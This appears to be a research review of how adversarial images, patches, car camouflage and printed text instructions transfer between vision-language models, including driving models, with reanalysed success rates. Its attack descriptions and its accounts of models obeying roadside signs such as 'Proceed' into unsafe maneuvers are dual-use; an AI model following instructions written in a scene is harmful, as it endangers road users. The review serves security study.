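$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{m} D_m\big(f_m(x_s+\delta),\, f_m(x_t)\big)$$

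Here $f_m$ is the $m$-th surrogate encoder and $D_m$ measures how far apart two sets of features are. If the attack works, a VLM that receives the altered source image describes the target instead.

Gupta and colleagues knew that targeted images had succeeded in earlier work, including *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2025). They point out that those attacks sought one particular result, while the jailbreaks had to work for any request, but they say it is unclear which differences between the studies matter most.

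Newer attacks work on recent commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used only three public CLIP encoders as surrogates. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, their images succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates for individual models between 62% and 86%. The ten included versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose weights are private. Some of the others have public weights, but the attack didn't use them.

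Halving the perturbation budget to 8/255 cut the attack's average success rate on six of these models from 81.4% to 47.7%. Besides altering descriptions, the full-strength attack reduced six models' accuracy on questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%. Longer reasoning did not reliably protect models. On GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning, which is discouraging for driving models that reason in text before choosing a path.

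Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested a similar attack on Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6 in August 2026 (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). Its average success rate was 66.7%, compared with 42% and 45% for two earlier methods. On six older commercial models, smoothing the images with a median filter lowered the success rate from 85.5% to 60.5%, so the perturbation didn't depend entirely on exact pixel values.

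In both papers, these percentages are based on how similar another language model rates the VLM's descriptions of the altered image and the target image. A score of about 0.5 out of 1 counts as success, so the VLM must describe roughly the same subject as the target but may get many details wrong or still mention something from the original scene. Making a vehicle carry out a particular maneuver could be considerably harder than reaching this score.

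The perturbations also cover the whole image, and attackers design each one for a single photograph. An attacker on the road needs a perturbation that works across both models and images, but these work only across models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) claims to be the first study of targeted perturbations that work on many images against closed models.

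### Why the goal matters

When Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations, they found outlines and shapes from the target image. The attack had added something like a faint picture of the target, which may explain why it works on unrelated encoders. Each encoder computes its own features from the altered pixels, rather than having the same $\delta$ added to its features, and two encoders with completely different features can still both recognize a market scene. In the terms of Gupta and colleagues, Nie's method is an attack on the input. The finding also fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that networks trained on similar data pick up the same faint patterns.

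The goal is also easier to reach than a jailbreak's. Many different descriptions of a market would count as success, and the model only has to describe what it sees, as its developers trained it to. A jailbreak has to overcome the model's training to refuse, and do so for requests the attacker hasn't seen.

Researchers have mostly tested a third goal, simply disturbing the encoder's features, on models that share an encoder.

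| Attacker's goal | Pixel budget | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get harmful text for any request (Schaeffer and colleagues) | None | Other open VLMs, some with the same encoder | Almost no transfer, except between near-copies |
| Make the model describe a chosen scene (Nie and colleagues) | 16/255 | Ten commercial VLMs | 77.1% average success |
| Make the model describe a chosen scene (Jia and colleagues) | 16/255 | Five newer commercial VLMs | 66.7% average success |
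| Disturb the features in any direction (Mei and colleagues) | 2/255 and 4/255 | VLMs with the attacked encoder | Captioning scores down by up to 94.5% |

The pixel budget can't explain this pattern, because the attack with the largest budget transferred least. But the studies also used different methods and models, and none of them tested all three goals on the same VLMs. The table therefore supports the idea that the goal matters, but it doesn't show how much.

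The high success rates for targeted attacks also contrast with a 2017 finding by Liu, Chen and colleagues that targeted attacks rarely transferred between image classifiers. Better methods explain part of the change. A looser definition of success probably explains some of the rest, because an attack on a classifier succeeded only if the classifier gave one exact label.

The lower rows are more relevant to vehicles than the first, because an attacker who wants a car to overlook a pedestrian needs it to misread the scene, not write harmful text. However, an attack that makes a model's action expert output one exact path may, like a jailbreak, fail to carry over to other models. It would have to exploit details of that model's later layers, which other models don't share.

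### Shared, retrained and private encoders

Suppose two carmakers freeze the same public encoder and train everything after it separately. If both cars receive the same altered frame, the encoder's features change by the same amount in both cars, $\Delta = f_v(x+\delta) - f_v(x)$. At this point in the network, $Q$ is the identity.

The cars may still respond differently, because their later parts have different weights. In a simplified case where each car has one output and the weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ point in unrelated directions, the random rotation calculation applies, and an attack optimized only for car A's output has about 2.5% as much effect on car B's. The weights should be more closely aligned than that when two carmakers train for the same task, but how much more is unknown.

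A feature-level attack that makes $\Delta$ large is likely to disturb both cars. Making the features resemble those of an empty road could be worse, because both carmakers have trained their software to treat such features as an empty road. Under this theory, attacks on features should transfer well between models that share a frozen encoder, while attacks on one model's exact output may work only on that model. This would explain why Mei and colleagues' attack through a shared encoder did so much damage while Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreaks failed to transfer.

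If a carmaker retrains the encoder lightly, its features should stay close to the public version's, as happened with the fine-tuned Llama models, and attacks should lose only some of their strength. Full retraining could move the features much further. Gupta and colleagues did not test retrained vision encoders, so both predictions are extrapolated from language models. Experiments on image classifiers have given conflicting results about how much full fine-tuning helps.

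If a carmaker trains a private encoder from scratch, the encoder's features should differ from those of any public model, so a perturbation that depends on a public encoder's exact features should do little harm. But the results on commercial VLMs show that this protection is incomplete, because an image with faint but recognizable content can mislead an encoder the attacker has never had access to. Imitating another scene therefore seems a better strategy against a private encoder than pushing a surrogate's features away from those of the original image.

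### Are large models becoming more alike?

The protection from a private encoder might also weaken over time. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, neural networks develop increasingly similar features as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality. Gupta and colleagues point out that this convergence might eventually let one attack work on many models.

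*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common ways of measuring similarity exaggerate the trend. Some scores rise with the number of features, even when two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs of layers to compare and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so larger networks are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

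To correct for chance similarity, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the samples so that the two networks' features no longer corresponded, and measured how much similarity remained. After this correction, the trend in measures of overall similarity largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which samples were each other's nearest neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

Two later papers dispute the scope of this result. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared the links in each network's minimum spanning tree, which connects all the samples using the shortest total length. More capable models agreed increasingly on these links as well as on near neighbors, so the convergence isn't only local. Agreement on distances was much weaker. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction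 for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the overall trend, and conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

Even strong convergence of this kind would not make $Q$ the identity, because rotating all of a network's features changes their values but leaves every distance, neighbor and spanning tree the same. The linear version of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall similarity, also ignores rotations, as Nie and colleagues note. In Gupta and colleagues' data, some pairs of unrelated language models had CKA scores as high as 0.99, although the cosine similarity between unrelated models was below 0.05 and attacks on their features mostly failed.

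Convergence would be more useful to an attacker who alters an image to imitate another scene. If the altered image lies close to the target scene in a surrogate's features, and a private encoder tends to place the same images near each other, the altered image may lie close to the target there too. But the studies of convergence measured similarity on ordinary samples. Attackers look for unusual images, which two networks could represent differently even if they match on all others.

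So far, results on commercial models show no clear trend toward easier transfer. Jia and colleagues ran an earlier method, MPCAttack, on successive versions of three model families. Its success rate fell from 45% on GPT-5.5 to between 25% and 32% on the GPT-5.6 models, and from 72% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 68% on Claude Opus 5. It rose from 67% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 71% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. The comparison is rough because successive versions differ in more than size.

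Better attack methods have made a much larger difference. Nie and colleagues' method succeeded 77.1% of the time, compared with 36.2% for a method published in 2025 that was tested with the same three surrogates on the same ten commercial models. A low transfer rate against a private encoder may therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a robust encoder.

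## Do attacks carry over between vision-language models that drive?

Attacks designed for one driving VLM usually do some harm to others, but the measured harm depends on the attack and on how researchers define success. In a simulator, patches designed on one research model made two others recommend an unsafe action in 58–74% of the frames tested. Digital perturbations that were transferred between two driving models did less than half the damage of those made with the target's own weights. Researchers have rarely run the same attack on task-specific networks, so these results can't yet show that driving VLMs share more weaknesses than the networks they replace.

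### Attacks with and without the target's weights

*Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ADvLM, the first attack designed specifically for driving VLMs. This white-box attack is meant to keep working when people phrase the same instruction differently and when the camera's view changes as the vehicle moves. It uses a language model to write several versions of each instruction, and selects video frames in which the target model attends to different parts of the scene. It then optimizes one perturbation to work across all these instructions and frames. The perturbation can change each pixel value by up to a tenth of the brightness range, or about 25/255, which is about three times the common limit of 8/255.

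The team tested ADvLM on Dolphins and DriveLM, two models that answer questions about driving scenes. The table gives their average scores for answer quality, out of 100. In the last column, the attacker had only the other model's weights.

| Model attacked | No attack | White-box attack | Attack transferred from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | 56.6 | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| Dolphins | 42.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |

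The transferred attack did 44% as much damage to DriveLM as the white-box attack, and 32% as much to Dolphins. Each percentage compares two attacks on the same model, so it measures how much of the damage an attacker can still do without the target's weights. It is not a transfer rate, which would compare the same attack on two models.

Rewording the questions weakened even the white-box attack. When Zhang and colleagues asked DriveLM each question in five equivalent ways, the average loss from their attack fell from 17.0 points to 6.6, and the loss from ordinary PGD fell from 14.1 to 1.7. An attacker who doesn't know a vehicle's exact prompt may do less harm than the main results suggest.

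The perturbations designed on DriveLM also worked on general VLMs not adapted to driving. On the same questions, LLaVA lost 17.9 points and GPT-4V, whose weights are private, lost 14.8. These losses are about as large as DriveLM's own under the white-box attack.

CAD, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses CLIP as its surrogate and needs no driving model. The attack alters an image so that its features move closer to those of a misleading text and away from those of the original image, while also trying to reverse CLIP's judgment of whether the scene is safe. GPT-4o writes the misleading text by starting from a bad driving decision and working backward to the misperceptions that could have caused it.

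CAD lowered Dolphins' score from 44.9 to 34.7, DriveLM's from 53.6 to 46.3, and GPT-4o's the most, from 47.6 to 33.9. A lower score doesn't always mean more wrong answers. DriveLM's score averages five measures, and one of them, accuracy, stayed at 70% under attack. Most of the drop came because its answers matched the reference answers less closely.

CLIP was the best surrogate for attacking Dolphins, which has a CLIP encoder, but only by a small margin. An attack designed on BLIP, another public model that links images and text, also left Dolphins with a score of 34.7, and one designed on CoCa left it with 35.1. Attacks designed on ALBEF and VLMo did about half and a third as much damage, respectively, as the one designed on CLIP. The choice of surrogate clearly matters, but in this test an attacker didn't need one with the target's type of encoder.

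### When the model controls a vehicle

Both teams also ran closed-loop tests, in which the model's output moves the vehicle and so changes what the camera sees next, on LMDrive, a VLM that drives in the open-source simulator CARLA. Zhang and colleagues, who had LMDrive's weights, raised its score for collisions with other vehicles from 0.83 to 2.95 and its score for running red lights from 0.65 to 1.47, where higher is worse.

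Wang and colleagues then tried ADvLM on LMDrive without using LMDrive's weights. The overall driving score fell from 49.3 to 47.0, which is less than the variation between runs. CAD reduced it to 40.0, a much clearer effect. Under CAD, the share of the route that LMDrive completed fell from 59.3% to 54.6%, but this was also within the variation between runs.

In a trial by Zhang and colleagues, Dolphins controlled a test vehicle told to go straight. The vehicle left its path in 7 of 10 runs with the perturbation and in none of 10 without it. Only two of the seven deviations triggered a warning and braking within half a second. The team computed the perturbation in real time and added it directly to the camera feed, so the attack was white-box and digital even though the vehicle was real. The trial shows that a model's wrong answers can make a vehicle move wrongly, but it doesn't test whether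 attacks transfer between models.

Wang and colleagues printed their patterns as patches and attached them to a model stop sign and an obstacle vehicle. They then sent two kinds of small robot car around a test track. Dolphins chose each maneuver, and the language model LLaMA converted it into wheel speeds and steering angles. The cars finished 13 of 18 runs without a collision when there were no patches, but only 2 of 18 with them.

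This is the strongest physical result on a driving VLM so far, because the attackers designed the patches without access to Dolphins' weights and the cars acted on the model's answers. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. But the team compared the patched objects with unpatched ones, so it's unclear how much harm ordinary stickers of the same size would have done. The cars also failed more than a quarter of their runs without any attack, and neither Dolphins nor LLaMA had extra training for the task.

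The same team found a weaker effect in a related test on photographs. They put patches on 140 images of traffic signs and asked Dolphins what a vehicle should do. The model's score fell from 56.6 to 54.2 with the smallest patches and to 46.5 with the largest, which were a quarter as wide as the image. Larger patches also hide more of the sign, which may explain part of the decline.

### When new wording counts as success

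In 2026, Bin Jahlan and colleagues reported some of the highest success rates for transferred attacks on driving scenes. Their attack has two stages. The first disturbs the objects that a detector finds in 60 frames of a video, with a budget of 32/255. The second disturbs regions that change between frames, with a budget of 16/255, to make it harder for the model to connect one moment with the next.

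The targets were two general models, Video-LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, and the driving model Dolphins. The videos came from two public driving datasets, 800 from BDD100K and 85 from nuScenes.

| Model | BDD100K, first stage only | BDD100K, both stages | nuScenes, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6% | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45% | 84.2% | 96.5% |
| Dolphins | 46.9% | 46.2% | 47.1% |

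These figures count changes in the wording of each model's descriptions. The measure is the number of different words that appear in both the old and the new description, divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The attack counts as successful if the word overlap between the two answers is below 0.5. Suppose a model first answers "The car slows because the light ahead is red" and then "A red traffic signal makes the vehicle brake". The answers share only "the" and "red" out of 14 different words, so the overlap is 0.14 and the attack counts as successful, although both answers describe the same correct decision.

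Some of the changes were more serious. In one example, Dolphins first described a car that moved forward and then stopped, but after the attack it left out the stop. The success rate doesn't separate such errors from harmless rewording. The experiment also didn't measure how much random noise of the same strength would change the descriptions, so some of the successes may have little to do with the attack's design.

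Dolphins was the least affected of the three, and the second stage did it no additional harm on BDD100K. Bin Jahlan and colleagues suggest that training a model for driving makes it more resistant. If so, results on general VLMs would overstate the danger to vehicles. But a model trained on driving descriptions may also use a smaller vocabulary, so any two of its answers would share more words. Wang and colleagues judged CAD by the quality of answers. It reduced scores by 23% for Dolphins, 19% for LLaVA and 14% for DriveLM, so training for driving did not consistently protect models in that test.

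A change in a model's stated reasoning may not change how it drives. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models by corrupting their text instructions with misspellings, scrambled words and odd capitalization, while leaving the images unchanged. Changes in the models' stated reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the planned path. Sometimes the reasoning changed but the path didn't, and sometimes the path changed a great deal while the reasoning stayed nearly the same.

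Image attacks might behave differently, but the result suggests that studies can overstate or miss the danger of an attack if they judge a driving model by its descriptions. Disturbed input can still make these models drive badly. In 50 simulated drives, the corrupted text pushed the vehicle significantly off course in up to 72% of cases.

### Patterns on cars and in street scenes

In *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a texture that covers an entire car. The texture is meant to disturb the features in Dolphins' encoder and projector when the model's camera views the car. The team ran all the tests in the CARLA simulator and did not print the texture.

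The team attacked only one VLM, Dolphins, and had access to its weights. "Universal" here means that one texture works for different questions and viewpoints, not that it works on different models. The team acknowledges that the attack still succeeds mainly in white-box settings.

The study includes a car with a random texture as a control, which most other studies lack. It also tests four earlier patterns, most of them designed to fool object detectors. The table shows how often each caused an error in planning, in predicting what other road users would do, or in perceiving the scene.

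| Pattern | Planning | Prediction | Perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texture | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Four earlier patterns | 14–36% | 16–40% | 4–18% |
| Universal Camouflage Attack | 78% | 56% | 28% |

An unusual paint job was therefore not enough to cause errors, but it did change the wording of Dolphins' answers. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the random texture reduced the similarity between answers to 0.60, and the adversarial texture reduced it to 0.41. Since the random texture changed so much of the wording without causing a counted error, the success rates in Bin Jahlan and colleagues' video tests could include many harmless changes in wording.

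The conditions also favored the attack. The camera was 5 or 10 meters from the car, and the success rate was 78% at 5 meters and 56% at 10. At 30 km/h, a vehicle covers 5 meters in 0.6 seconds, so a planner would usually have to act well before the attack is at its strongest. The camera also looked down on the car at angles of 22.5 to 67.5 degrees, and the attack was weakest at 22.5 degrees, the angle closest to the almost level view that a camera on a car normally has.

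Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *PhysPatch*, tested transfer much more widely. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates to design patches meant to make 12 general VLMs report a stop sign that wasn't there, which could cause a car to stop in traffic. The method chooses each patch's position, shape and content to suit the scene, and limits it to about 1% of the image.

The test used 992 images from nuScenes. Each model had to describe the object most likely to affect the vehicle's next decision, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer matched the false stop sign. The attack's success rate averaged 24% across the 12 models, ranging from 10.9% on Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% on GPT-4o. Two older patch methods never exceeded a 9% success rate. No model reported a stop sign in the unaltered images.

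Nie and colleagues perturbed the whole image with the same limit of 16/255 per pixel, and their attacks succeeded 77% of the time on commercial models. The models and goals differed, but confining a change of that strength to 1% of the image probably makes the attack much harder.

Although PhysPatch produces patches, these results are digital. The 16/255 limit also applies inside the patch, which starts out as a copy of the surface it covers, so a printed version would differ only faintly from that surface. A printer or a change in daylight could easily alter the colors by more. Guo and colleagues tried physical patches in 10 real scenes. They show one success but don't give a success rate.

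Each patch is also designed for a single scene, so PhysPatch demonstrates reuse across models but not across images. None of the 12 models was built for driving. PhysPatch excludes the driving models Dolphins and DriveLM, arguing that such models work only in narrow situations and would be less representative. That is reasonable for a study of general VLMs, but it leaves open whether the attack would be weaker against a model that a carmaker has adapted.

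### Three driving models and two roadside scenes

Fernandez and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer between driving VLMs. They designed patches for Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, then tried each patch on all three models. The attacker could query a model about 6,000 times while designing a patch for it, but couldn't see its weights.

Both scenes take place in CARLA. In the first, a vehicle approaches a crosswalk at 30 km/h while a pedestrian is crossing. The patch is on a bus shelter, and the attacker wants the model to recommend accelerating or keeping its speed. In the second, the vehicle drives on a highway at 85 km/h with a concrete barrier on its right. The patch is on a billboard, visible from about 80 meters, and the attacker wants the model to recommend turning right.

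The team ran five trials per scene for each combination of patch and model. They recorded the model's recommendation every half second, which gave 8 to 12 frames per trial. The attack success rate is the share of these frames in which the model recommended the unsafe action.

On the models they were designed for, the patches succeeded in 72–84% of frames at the crosswalk and 74–86% on the highway. On the other models, they succeeded in 58–72% and 62–74%. In the paper's notation, the transfer rate from model $i$ to model $j$ is

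$$T_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{ii}}$$

where $\mathrm{ASR}_{ij}$ is the success rate on model $j$ of a patch designed on model $i$.

The published tables depart from this formula in one place. LeapVAD's crosswalk patch succeeded in 71.7% of frames on LeapVAD and 72.1% on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate is 72.1/71.7 = 1.01. The paper gives 0.85, which is 72.1% divided by 84.4%, the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch. The highway table has the same error, giving 0.87 instead of 74.3/73.9 = 1.01. The table below uses the formula throughout.

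| Patch designed on | Tested on | Crosswalk success | Crosswalk transfer rate | Highway success | Highway transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | OmniDrive | 58.3% | 0.77 | 61.7% | 0.79 |
| Dolphins | LeapVAD | 62.1% | 0.82 | 65.4% | 0.84 |
| OmniDrive | Dolphins | 61.7% | 0.73 | 64.2% | 0.75 |
| OmniDrive | LeapVAD | 68.5% | 0.81 | 70.8% | 0.83 |
| LeapVAD | Dolphins | 65.2% | 0.91 | 68.1% | 0.92 |
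| LeapVAD | OmniDrive | 72.1% | 1.01 | 74.3% | 1.01 |

The correction raises the average transfer rate slightly, from 0.815 to 0.84 at the crosswalk and from 0.833 to 0.85 on the highway, but it matters much more for the paper's explanation of why the patches transfer.

Fernandez and colleagues give each model a vulnerability score, the average transfer rate of the patches from the other two models. In their tables, OmniDrive has the lowest score in both scenes. They conclude that its EVA-02 encoder partly isolates it from patches designed on the other two models, which they describe as CLIP-based. With the correction, OmniDrive's score rises from 0.81 to 0.89 at the crosswalk and from 0.83 to 0.90 on the highway, making it the highest in both scenes, above Dolphins (0.82 and 0.84) and LeapVAD (0.81 and 0.83).

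The paper's results also don't support the claim that a shared type of encoder increases transfer. Between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which the paper presents as the most closely related pair, the transfer rate averaged over both directions is 0.86 at the crosswalk and 0.88 on the highway. It is higher between LeapVAD and OmniDrive, which have different encoders, at 0.91 and 0.92.

In crosswalk frames, the three models were similarly vulnerable to patches made for other models, which succeeded in an average of 63% of frames on Dolphins, 65% on OmniDrive and 65% on LeapVAD. LeapVAD's patch has a high transfer rate partly because it was the least successful on its own model, which makes the denominator small. That high rate therefore doesn't show that OmniDrive is the most vulnerable model.

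Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Five trials of about 10 frames each give about 50 frames. Even if these were independent, a success rate of 65% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Frames from the same approach resemble one another, so the true margin is probably larger. Fernandez and colleagues report narrower intervals of 4 to 6 points. They also attribute 77–82% of each model's vulnerability to its vision encoder, but don't explain how they calculated this.

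### How long does the error last?

A planner might ignore a single bad recommendation, so Fernandez and colleagues also measured how persistent the errors were at the crosswalk, using a looser criterion that counted every frame in which the patch shifted the model's answer in the intended direction. The patches did this in 78.5–89.1% of frames on the models they were designed for and 64.7–79.4% on the others. LeapVAD's patch was the most persistent on other models, averaging 76.6%.

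According to the paper, errors this persistent could overwhelm safety measures designed for brief mistakes. Whether they do depends on how the rest of the vehicle uses the model's answers. At these rates, a transferred patch would leave about two to four frames unaffected in an approach of 8 to 12 frames. A planner that follows the majority of recent answers would probably keep going, while one that brakes after any credible report of a pedestrian might stop in time.

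The experiment can't distinguish between these outcomes. The paper calls its tests closed-loop, but its procedure is to record the vehicle's approach and collect each model's answers about the frames. It gives no data on collisions or stopping distances.

A more basic problem is that the study didn't use an ordinary poster as a control. The team ran trials without a patch to measure how often each model recommends the unsafe action anyway, but didn't subtract that rate from the results. If it were 20% for every model, the OmniDrive-to-Dolphins transfer rate at the crosswalk would fall from 0.73 to 0.65. Trials without a patch also can't show how a bright advertisement in the same place would affect the models.

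This control is especially desirable because an additional patch, which the team designed on all three models together, succeeded in 63.5–69.8% of frames, no better than the patch designed for LeapVAD did on the other models. The patches may all exploit the same weakness, or a vivid poster beside the road may cause some of the errors whatever its pattern. Kong and colleagues' random texture caused no errors in Dolphins, which makes the second explanation less likely, but that texture was on a car in a different scene.

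### Would task-specific networks have done better?

A fair comparison would need to include a harmless pattern as a control and test the same attack on task-specific networks. To show what would happen on the road, it would also need to include the vehicle's other sensors and a planner that acts on the model's output. None of the six main studies includes all four.

| Study | Harmless pattern as control | Task-specific network attacked | Other sensors | Output moves a vehicle |
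|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Role not reported | Yes, in a simulator and a test vehicle |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Role not reported | Yes, in a simulator and robot cars |
| Bin Jahlan and colleagues | No | No | None | No |
| Kong and colleagues | Random texture | No | None | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | No | None | No |
| Fernandez and colleagues | No | No | None | No |

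*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing comparison. It tests an attack on both VLMs that drive and systems with specialized modules for perception, prediction and planning. The attack uses an image generator to slightly alter a camera image, choosing the changes that most disturb the features of the target's transformer, a type of network found in both designs. It substantially degraded both, and altered images made using one model also worked against others.

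This suggests that at least some of the weakness comes from a widely used type of network, which a developer may choose with or without a VLM. But the specialized modules in this study are parts of end-to-end systems, not the independent networks of an older vehicle. The attack is also digital, and designing it requires gradients from the target model's transformer.

Kong and colleagues also found that patterns designed mostly for object detectors caused planning errors in Dolphins in 14–36% of cases, so some attacks can transfer from a task-specific network to a VLM. They did not test whether the VLM camouflage works on a detector.

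The transfer rates don't show that attacks carry over more readily between VLMs than between ordinary detectors. The corrected averages for VLMs, 0.84 and 0.85, lie between the two rates for Eykholt and colleagues' stop-sign posters, which carried over between detectors at a rate of about 1 in the lab and 0.55 outdoors. The VLMs were tested in a simulator, which is closer to the lab, where attacks carried over between detectors at least as readily. The comparison is only rough, because hiding a sign from a detector is a different goal from changing a VLM's recommendation.

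There is even less evidence that a shared backbone causes the transfer. BLIP was as good a surrogate as CLIP against Dolphins, and the corrected matrix shows the most transfer between two models with different encoders. But none of these experiments compares driving models known to have exactly the same frozen encoder, where theory and tests on ordinary photographs predict the most transfer.

Researchers could test whether a shared encoder makes attacks transfer more easily by comparing three pairs of models: two driving VLMs with the same encoder, two with unrelated encoders, and two separately trained detectors. Each test would use the same size of patch in the same scene, give the attacker equal access to the source model, and include an ordinary poster as a control. If the patches transferred equally well in all three pairs, sharing an encoder would add little to the risk. If they transferred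 much better within the pair with the same encoder, carmakers would have a reason to avoid building on the same frozen public encoder.

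## Can words written in the scene mislead many models at once?

The same written words can mislead many general VLMs because, if the models can all read, an attacker doesn't need to match their internal features. In the broadest test, researchers chose printed instructions without querying the target models. These instructions worked at least 95% of the time on seven of the ten models in a simulated navigation task. In other tests, some models read the words but mostly ignored them. None of the tests used a VLM trained for driving.

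### Labels and instructions

Most task-specific networks lack this weakness because they can't read text. Even a traffic-sign network only chooses from a fixed list of signs, so the word "proceed" on a poster has no meaning for it. A forged speed-limit sign can fool it, but the forgery has to resemble a sign on the list.

A typographic attack, one of two main ways to use text against a VLM, puts a misleading label in the scene. In 2021, Goh and colleagues found that when they stuck a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), later work traced this to a few components that copy information about text into the encoder's summary of the whole image. These components are in the last layers of CLIP's encoder. The weakness appears in CLIP models of all sizes.

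The other is prompt injection, in which the text is an instruction. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) attributes it to language models' inability to reliably tell data from instructions. Unlike a label, which makes the model misjudge what is in the scene, an instruction can work even if the model describes the scene correctly, because the model treats the words as a reason to act. Text can also cause delay. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words in a scene that make a robot's model reason for longer than it needs to.

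### Early tests on driving questions

In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested misleading text on four general VLMs. They used 1,000 LingoQA questions about real traffic scenes and more than 300 questions about 100 images from the CARLA simulator. For each LingoQA question, a language model wrote a false answer of at most ten words, such as "15 cars" when the right answer was 10, and the team added it to the image digitally. The table shows how often an automated judge rated a model's answer with the text as equivalent to its answer without the text.

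| Model | LingoQA | Counting objects in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 33% | 20% |
| Imp | 48% | 17% |
| VILA | 54% | 18% |
| LLaVA | 40% | 35% |

The text changed many of every model's answers, but the attacker knew each question and its correct answer in advance. In one case, Qwen-VL recommended a fatal maneuver, then corrected itself as it reasoned about the danger.

Chung and colleagues also compared text with pixel perturbations designed on CLIP and on ALBEF, another public model, with a budget of 16/255. The perturbations left 37% and 35% of answers unchanged. The text left 7% unchanged, but that figure appears to come from Qwen-VL's results for a longer text that addressed several questions at once. A text that addressed only the counting question left 40% of Qwen-VL's answers unchanged, so it was slightly weaker than the perturbations.

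*PG-Attack* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. It used public vision-language models to design a perturbation for the important objects in each CARLA image, then added misleading text. The combination fooled GPT-4V, Qwen-VL and Imp, and won a competition at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The paper doesn't give a success rate for each model or separate the effect of the text from that of the perturbation. Chung and colleagues used text alone and scored between 47 and 54 out of 100 on the same competition's measure, which multiplies the success rate by a factor for how closely the altered image resembles the original. Their images changed little, so these scores correspond to a success rate of about half.

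### Signs that give orders

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used written commands instead of false answers. They gave two general VLMs, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, the chain of questions that the driving system DriveLM asks about its six camera images. An attack succeeded if the model chose the action the attacker wanted, such as driving on while pedestrians were crossing.

On street images that the team had not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose that action 82% of the time with a sign and 2% without one, an increase of about 80 percentage points. InternVL chose it 51% of the time with a sign and 33% without one, an increase of only 18 points.

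The words mattered most, but a legible command could still fail because of the sign's appearance. In one scene, GPT-4o correctly stopped despite a sign that read "Proceed", then drove on when the researchers changed the sign's colors and kept the word.

The team also printed signs and photographed them from a small robot car while another robot blocked its path. The table shows how often each model recommended moving forward.

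| Model | No sign | Sign on the other robot | Sign beside the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one answer, GPT-4o noted that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving because the sign suggested it was safe. This was a failure of judgment more than of perception. The team removed the signs for the comparison without an attack, so the experiment doesn't show what effect signs with harmless text would have had.

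These results show that a sign can be reused across images, but not that it transfers between models, because Burbano and colleagues designed separate signs for each model. Ling, Hu and colleagues tested transfer more directly in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). Without querying the target models, they used one pre-trained model to check which candidate instructions were easiest to read. They then tried the instructions on ten VLMs from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the word the attacker had asked for.

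In a simulated outdoor navigation task, the instructions succeeded 95–98% of the time on seven models, 73% and 44% on two Llama models, and 31% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 44% was for Llama 3.2 11B, which the researchers name as an example of a model for checking legibility. A pixel attack usually works best on the model used to design it, but here that model may have been among the least affected.

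With a small camera-equipped vehicle, success rates ranged from 80% to 98% on six models. Three conditions limit what this implies for road traffic:

- **Distance.** At 1 meter, the success rate was 81–99%, but at 5 meters it was only 5–36%.
- **Size.** In the outdoor simulator, an object carrying the text had almost no effect when it filled 3% of the image, with success rates of 0–8%. A square sign as wide as the bus-shelter patch that Fernandez and colleagues tested would fill less than 1%. A sharper camera could read smaller text, however.
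- **The assistant's name.** The researchers told every model that its name was Nova, and the printed text used that name. In a small trial, four models all ignored an instruction addressed to a different name. If carmakers give their models different names, or none, one sign may work on fewer of them.

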